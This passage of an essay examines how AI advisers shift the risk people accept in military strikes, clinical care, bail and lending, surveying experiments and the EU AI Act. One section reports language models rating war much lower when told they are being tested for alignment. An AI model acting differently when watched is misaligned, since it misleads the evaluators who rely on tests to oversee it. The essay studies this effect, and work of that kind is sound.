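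Boldness can also come from the commander. Israel's Lavender system searches databases for suspected combatants, and critics have blamed it for hasty strikes in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think it likely that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required. If so, commanders set the system's threshold according to their tolerance for killing civilians, and the software applied that threshold to more targets.

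The hardest case for the argument is Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. More deference to the system would have saved the passengers. By firing, the crew sought to avoid the risk of an attack on the ship but accepted the risk of killing civilians.

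Algorithm aversion may not be the whole explanation, because the crew could have fired even if they had given the system some weight. Suppose the captain considered losing the ship nine times as bad as shooting down an airliner, so that the threshold for firing was a 10% risk of attack. If the system's reading had reduced the perceived risk from 60% to 15%, the captain would still have fired. If the captain had considered the two disasters equally bad, the threshold would have been 50% and the same reading would have prevented the shot. Better information protects civilians only if it lowers perceived risk below the threshold, which depends on how much the crew cares about the people in the aircraft.

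Deference to automated systems has also been fatal. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths. Operators had got used to relying on the automatic settings. In both accidents, as on the Vincennes, forces fired at aircraft that posed no threat. The Patriot accidents happened partly because people relied on a system's error, while the Vincennes crew fired because they rejected a correct reading.

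The causes of a 2026 strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, during the war on Iran, remain in dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes reports, citing US officials, that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a human makes the final decision and that he does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

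Each explanation would mean something different for risk appetite. If the intelligence was out of date, officers may have believed that the building held no children and accepted no more risk to civilians than usual. If they ignored warnings, they may have knowingly accepted a higher risk, or they may have thought the warnings were wrong. If they relied on the AI without checking, they may never have considered the danger. To tell these apart, investigators would have to establish how likely the officers thought it was that the building held civilians.

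## Designing and testing an AI adviser

After a strike, investigators can ask how much risk to civilians the officers thought they were accepting. The designer of an AI adviser has to ask beforehand how much risk people should accept, because every recommendation assumes a threshold for acceptable risk. Until someone answers that question, an organisation may find that its staff have become more willing to risk a harm but can't say whether this is a fault.

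### Which risk appetite is the right one?

The easiest standard for an AI adviser is what staff did before it arrived, but they may not have had a single practice to preserve. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical care physicians decided how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without AI, their choices for each case included an average of 7.7 different treatments, and only 47% of their choices were ones that a panel of experts considered optimal.

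People's existing decisions can also be biased in one direction, particularly where the mistakes of being too harsh stay hidden, as when lenders refuse loans or judges deny bail. Kentucky's judges accepted a greater risk of new crimes after the state began to recommend lenient bail. If they had been jailing too many harmless people, the change was an improvement.

An advantage of official policy is that someone chose the threshold openly and can be asked to defend it. However, a policy applies one threshold to people with different preferences. For example, the American guideline on preventive drugs for breast cancer implies the same ratio of harms for every woman, although some would mind the side effects far more than others.

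That is a reason to ask the people who bear the risk how much of it they would accept. Asking works well for a man deciding on a biopsy, since he would suffer from either a missed cancer or a needless procedure. It works badly in a bail court, where the defendant suffers if the judge is too cautious about crime and a future victim suffers if the judge is too lenient. People may also lack settled preferences. Patients' choices between surgery and radiation changed with how the options were described, and many of the Korean savers may have had no firm view about risk until they saw a recommendation.

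An AI adviser could reasonably use the person's own threshold when one person bears both harms, and a public policy when different people bear them. Testers still need to know how people decide without the adviser to measure any change it causes, but that comparison can't show whether the change was good.

An AI adviser can change how often people take a risk and still make their decisions more accurate. In a hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, participants' pay made hiring a bad applicant and rejecting a good one equally costly, so the right threshold for hiring was known. Participants hired 67% of applicants without recommendations, 75% with a plain algorithm, and 61% with a complementary algorithm that withheld some recommendations. Both algorithms made their decisions more accurate. Evaluators who used the unaided hiring rate as the target would have counted both changes as faults.

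### Leaving out the recommendation

If the person knows things the algorithm doesn't, withholding the recommendation can keep that knowledge in the decision. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested a similar idea with 290 people in Britain, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI. Others saw a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without extra help. Another group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

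The measure was the cut-off c from signal detection theory, which falls as people become more willing to say the theme is there. Compared with no AI, c was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. In both groups, it also fell between the training round and the test. With evidence alone, it was 0.09 lower, which could be chance. Accuracy was about the same in every group, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the shift. However, leaving out the recommendation increased the time per puzzle from 28.9 to 48.5 seconds.

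The shift that Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias" may have been a correction. Participants were very reluctant to report a theme at first, with a fitted baseline of 1.16, and the recommendations moved them towards the neutral value of zero. That was the right direction if both errors were equally bad and themes were present about half the time. Participants may also have come to believe that themes were more common, which would lower c without any change in risk appetite. The gap between 0.19 and 0.09 is small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that evidence alone is better than a plain recommendation.

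The sepsis experiment found the opposite of what designers might expect. Each physician worked through up to six cases, all but one with advice from an AI that performed poorly on complex patients. Some physicians saw a single recommended treatment, and others saw looser advice meant to leave them more room to think.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
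|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Recommending a single treatment clearly worked better than naming options to avoid, but its advantage over no advice could be due to chance. Physicians chose the exact treatment recommended more often than they would have alone (27% instead of 8%), and poor advice influenced them about as much as good advice. But when the recommendation was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, and those choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. Some physicians also said the advice made them think harder, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

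These physicians could adjust the advice because they had about a dozen combinations of fluid and medication to choose from. A clinician who must either call the police or send medical help can't make such adjustments, which may be why instructions from a biased model did more damage in the crisis hotline experiment than the sepsis recommendations did here. Leaving out the recommendation is therefore more promising for yes-or-no decisions than for graded ones.

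### Stating the threshold and showing both errors

An adviser that makes recommendations could state the threshold behind them. A bank's screen might read "Reject: 14% risk of default. This bank rejects above 10%." A loan officer who disagreed could then tell whether they objected to the prediction or to the bank's policy.

This is easy to do, but nobody seems to have tested whether it helps. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people combine AI advice with their own beliefs, lists the threshold behind a recommendation as something future experiments could vary. Officers might adopt the bank's 10% even for customers it doesn't suit, or they might ignore it, as the child-protection teams in Douglas County ignored figures they could have used to set a threshold.

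Designers could also fit the threshold to the user. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, retina specialists who read photographs of the back of the eye seldom raised false alarms, but differed in how much disease they found. The study suggests pairing readers who rarely report disease with a more sensitive AI, but it did not test such pairs. These readers might learn to discount the extra warnings. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people interpret a recommendation in light of how the algorithm generally makes them, so a manager learns very little from a "hire" recommendation if the algorithm recommends hiring nearly everyone.

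A screen could also show the chance of each error. Among 100 patients with a 20% risk of a disease, treating everyone means 80 needless treatments, and treating no one means 20 missed cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), an experiment with 46 people and two AI tools for disease screening, proposes using icon arrays (grids of small symbols with the affected people marked) to show how common a disease is.

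Error counts alone can mislead because 80 needless treatments look worse than 20 missed cases. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, the 20 misses from treating no one are as bad as 180 needless treatments, so treating everyone does less harm. The screen therefore has to show how bad each error is as well as how many there would be, which again requires deciding whose weights to use.

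*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) offers some evidence that people are better at telling an AI's correct answers from its wrong ones when they read arguments both for and against them. People who read only arguments for the AI's answer accepted 74% of its correct answers but also 58% of its wrong ones. For people who read the model's reasoning, the figures were 75% and 54%. The experiment was about whether to believe an answer, not how much risk to accept.

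### Asking for the person's judgement first

Recent trials don't show that people make better decisions when they record their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. However, a doctor who has already written down a diagnosis should be harder to sway, and mock jurors blamed radiologists less when the radiologists had first read the scan without the AI.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either from the start or after giving their own answers. Doctors averaged 75% before seeing any AI advice, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first, though the difference between the last two could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

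The second opinion was also flawed because the doctors pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but Everett and colleagues saw signs that the doctors' answers influenced it. A better design would withhold those answers until the AI has given its opinion.

Committing to a judgement before seeing an AI's advice may not keep people independent of it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five doctors who made a diagnosis before using the AI ended up agreeing with it more than six who used it throughout. Experience rather than the order may explain the difference, because the first five were all specialists and three of the other six were still in training.

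### Warnings on unusual cases

The adviser could also withhold its prediction when it is likely to be wrong, and tell the user so. McLaughlin and Spiess's case for a "don't know" message assumes that the message itself does no harm, but Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues found that it can do harm (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025).

In one study, researchers asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients with sudden breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each disease had its own treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians saw an AI prediction for every disease. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers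 only the diseases for which the message would have appeared.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Needless treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| All predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The message prevented the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral gave no information about whether the patient had the disease. Some may still have taken it as a sign of good health, or focused on the diseases for which they saw a prediction.

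The clinicians' diagnoses showed a similar pattern of errors, so they probably seemed bolder about leaving a disease untreated because they perceived less risk. They also rated the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100, so comparing treatment decisions at equal ratings could show whether their treatment thresholds changed too.

Experience with decision support may reduce the problem. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support in their work and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small for a reliable comparison.

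Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, but in real use the AI would also have to detect its own errors. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), medical language models declined to answer in only 13% of the cases where human judges thought they should. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that abstention can harm patients with conditions that are rare in the data, even when the model's confidence looks accurate on average. A more useful message might name the disease the clinician still has to rule out, but that wording would need its own trial.

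### Setting the adviser's attitude to risk

Designers can also try to change the adviser's own risk tolerance. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small language models a 13-question risk-tolerance test used in financial planning. With a neutral prompt, all six had average scores. A prompt with an aggressive tone raised the score of one version of Llama 3.1 from 26 to 42, and a cautious tone lowered it to 15.

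Prompts moved the models' attitude to risk in the right direction but did not control how far it moved. Showing a model up to 40 choices made by an investor with the desired attitude did not help, but training it on many such choices did. With the better of two training methods, the models' answers to new questions matched the desired attitude 85% to 98% of the time.

Training the models on lotteries changed their attitude to financial risks much more than to risks in health or other areas. The model trained to be boldest also rated risky activities as less dangerous than the other models did. A user of such a model could receive bolder advice together with a lower estimate of the danger, and could not separate the two. It would be safer to produce the prediction first and apply the chosen threshold in a separate step that anyone can inspect.

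*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one model whose risk aversion can be adjusted during use. This would save an organisation from training a new model for each level of caution, but someone would still have to choose the level.

Two simple measures have reduced escalation in military simulations. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral 7B, play the leaders of eight states over 14 simulated days. Each action earned a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score was 6.37 with the original settings.

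The first measure was to lower the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01. This cut the average to 3.33. The second was to add a short instruction to the prompt. Telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average to 2.76, and telling it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary cut the average to 4.61. A summary of research on escalation lowered the average by only 8%.

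Elbaum and Panter's results are too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model, starting from a peaceful situation, and no human received its advice. They also did not measure whether the states achieved their aims, so the calmer leaders may have accepted a greater risk of losing something important. Even with the de-escalation prompt, the average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it. A low temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is peaceful.

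An AI adviser's attitude is hard to check because its answers can change when it is told it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's average fell.

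The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 of the models when the sentence was left out, but civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 when it was included. An organisation that announces a test may therefore measure an attitude that its staff will never see at work. It should use prompts that look like ordinary requests and compare the results with those of an announced test.

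### A test with three groups

The adviser's attitude to risk matters only through its effect on people, so an organisation also has to test how people respond to it. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an AI adviser changes how much risk of default its loan officers accept. It randomly assigns the officers to three groups and gives them past applications to assess. The first group works without an aid, the second sees the AI's prediction, and the third sees the prediction and a recommendation. For each application, the officers record how likely they think default is, then approve or reject the loan.

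The bank should also run the AI for the first two groups, without showing them anything extra, so that it knows what the AI would have recommended.

Suppose three groups of loan officers review applications they consider 20% likely to default. Officers with no aid reject 50%, those shown a prediction reject 60%, and those shown both a prediction and a recommendation reject 45%. At the same perceived risk, the prediction has made officers more cautious about default, raising the rejection rate by 10 percentage points. Adding the recommendation has lowered it by 15 points. A bank that compared only the complete aid with no aid would see a fall of 5 points and might conclude that the aid had little effect.

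The 45% rejection rate should also be split by what the AI recommended. Perhaps the AI recommended rejection for half of these applications and approval for the other half, and officers rejected 65% of the first half and 25% of the second. If the group that saw only the prediction rejected 60% of both halves, the recommendation to reject raised the rejection rate by 5 percentage points and the recommendation to approve lowered it by 35. The officers moved towards the advice in both cases, though much further when it favoured approval, rather than becoming bolder in general.

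To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rejection rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent decisions. But one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each officer makes 20 decisions at this level of perceived risk, and the correlation between them is 0.1, the bank needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many decisions.

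| Comparison | Rejection rates | Independent decisions per group | Officers per group, with 20 decisions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid and prediction | 50% and 60% | 385 | 56 |
| Prediction, without and with recommendation | 60% and 45% | 171 | 25 |
| No aid and prediction with recommendation | 50% and 45% | 1,562 | 227 |

With 60 officers in each group, the bank could probably detect the first two differences but not the third. It would learn more from the same officers by fitting a curve to their decisions at all levels of perceived risk, as Green and Chen did.

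Officers may write down the AI's estimate of 20% while privately believing 30%, which would make them look more cautious than they are. Paying officers for accurate estimates would discourage this. Writing down a risk can also change the decision that follows, so some officers in each group should decide without writing an estimate. If their rejection rates differ from their colleagues', the bank should collect estimates and decisions from separate people.

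The bank should also give each officer the AI either for the whole test or not at all. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain that people carry habits from aided decisions into unaided ones. Suppose officers reject 45% of applications with the AI and would reject 50% if they had never had it, a fall of 5 points. If officers who usually have the AI reject 47% without it, comparing their aided and unaided decisions would show a fall of only 2 points. The sepsis experiment has this weakness, since its unaided decisions came from physicians who saw advice on their other cases.

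Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use. They propose a trial in which some people have the aid throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different times. Comparing long-time users with people who have just received the aid shows how habit changes its effect, while comparing people who have just lost it with those who never had it shows whether past use has changed unaided decisions.

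Which group did best still depends on the standard chosen at the start. If the bank's policy is to reject every applicant above a 10% risk, all the applications at 20% should be rejected, and the group with only the prediction came closest to doing that. If the policy is to reject only those above 25%, none of these applications should be rejected, and the group with the recommendation did best.

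### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or override the system's output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output.

The requirement does not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems in listed fields, including credit scoring, take effect on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed these rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real"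 and argues that they mainly bought time.

Under the FDA's guidance, software that advises clinicians can stay outside the US medical device rules only if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, among other conditions. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a legally non-binding document the United States launched in 2023, says states should train personnel to understand what such systems can and can't do and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

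None of these provisions requires anyone to measure whether an aid changes how much risk people accept. A loan officer could understand automation bias, check every file and sometimes override the software, yet reject more applicants at the same perceived risk than they did before using it.

CSET also recommends that military commanders decide in advance when and where staff may use an AI system, and prepare them to adjust its settings as risk tolerance changes. It says operators involved in lethal decisions should pass an examination, and units should record errors and harm. But a record of incidents could easily miss a shift in risk appetite, because each decision may look reasonable by itself and the shift appears only when someone compares many decisions.
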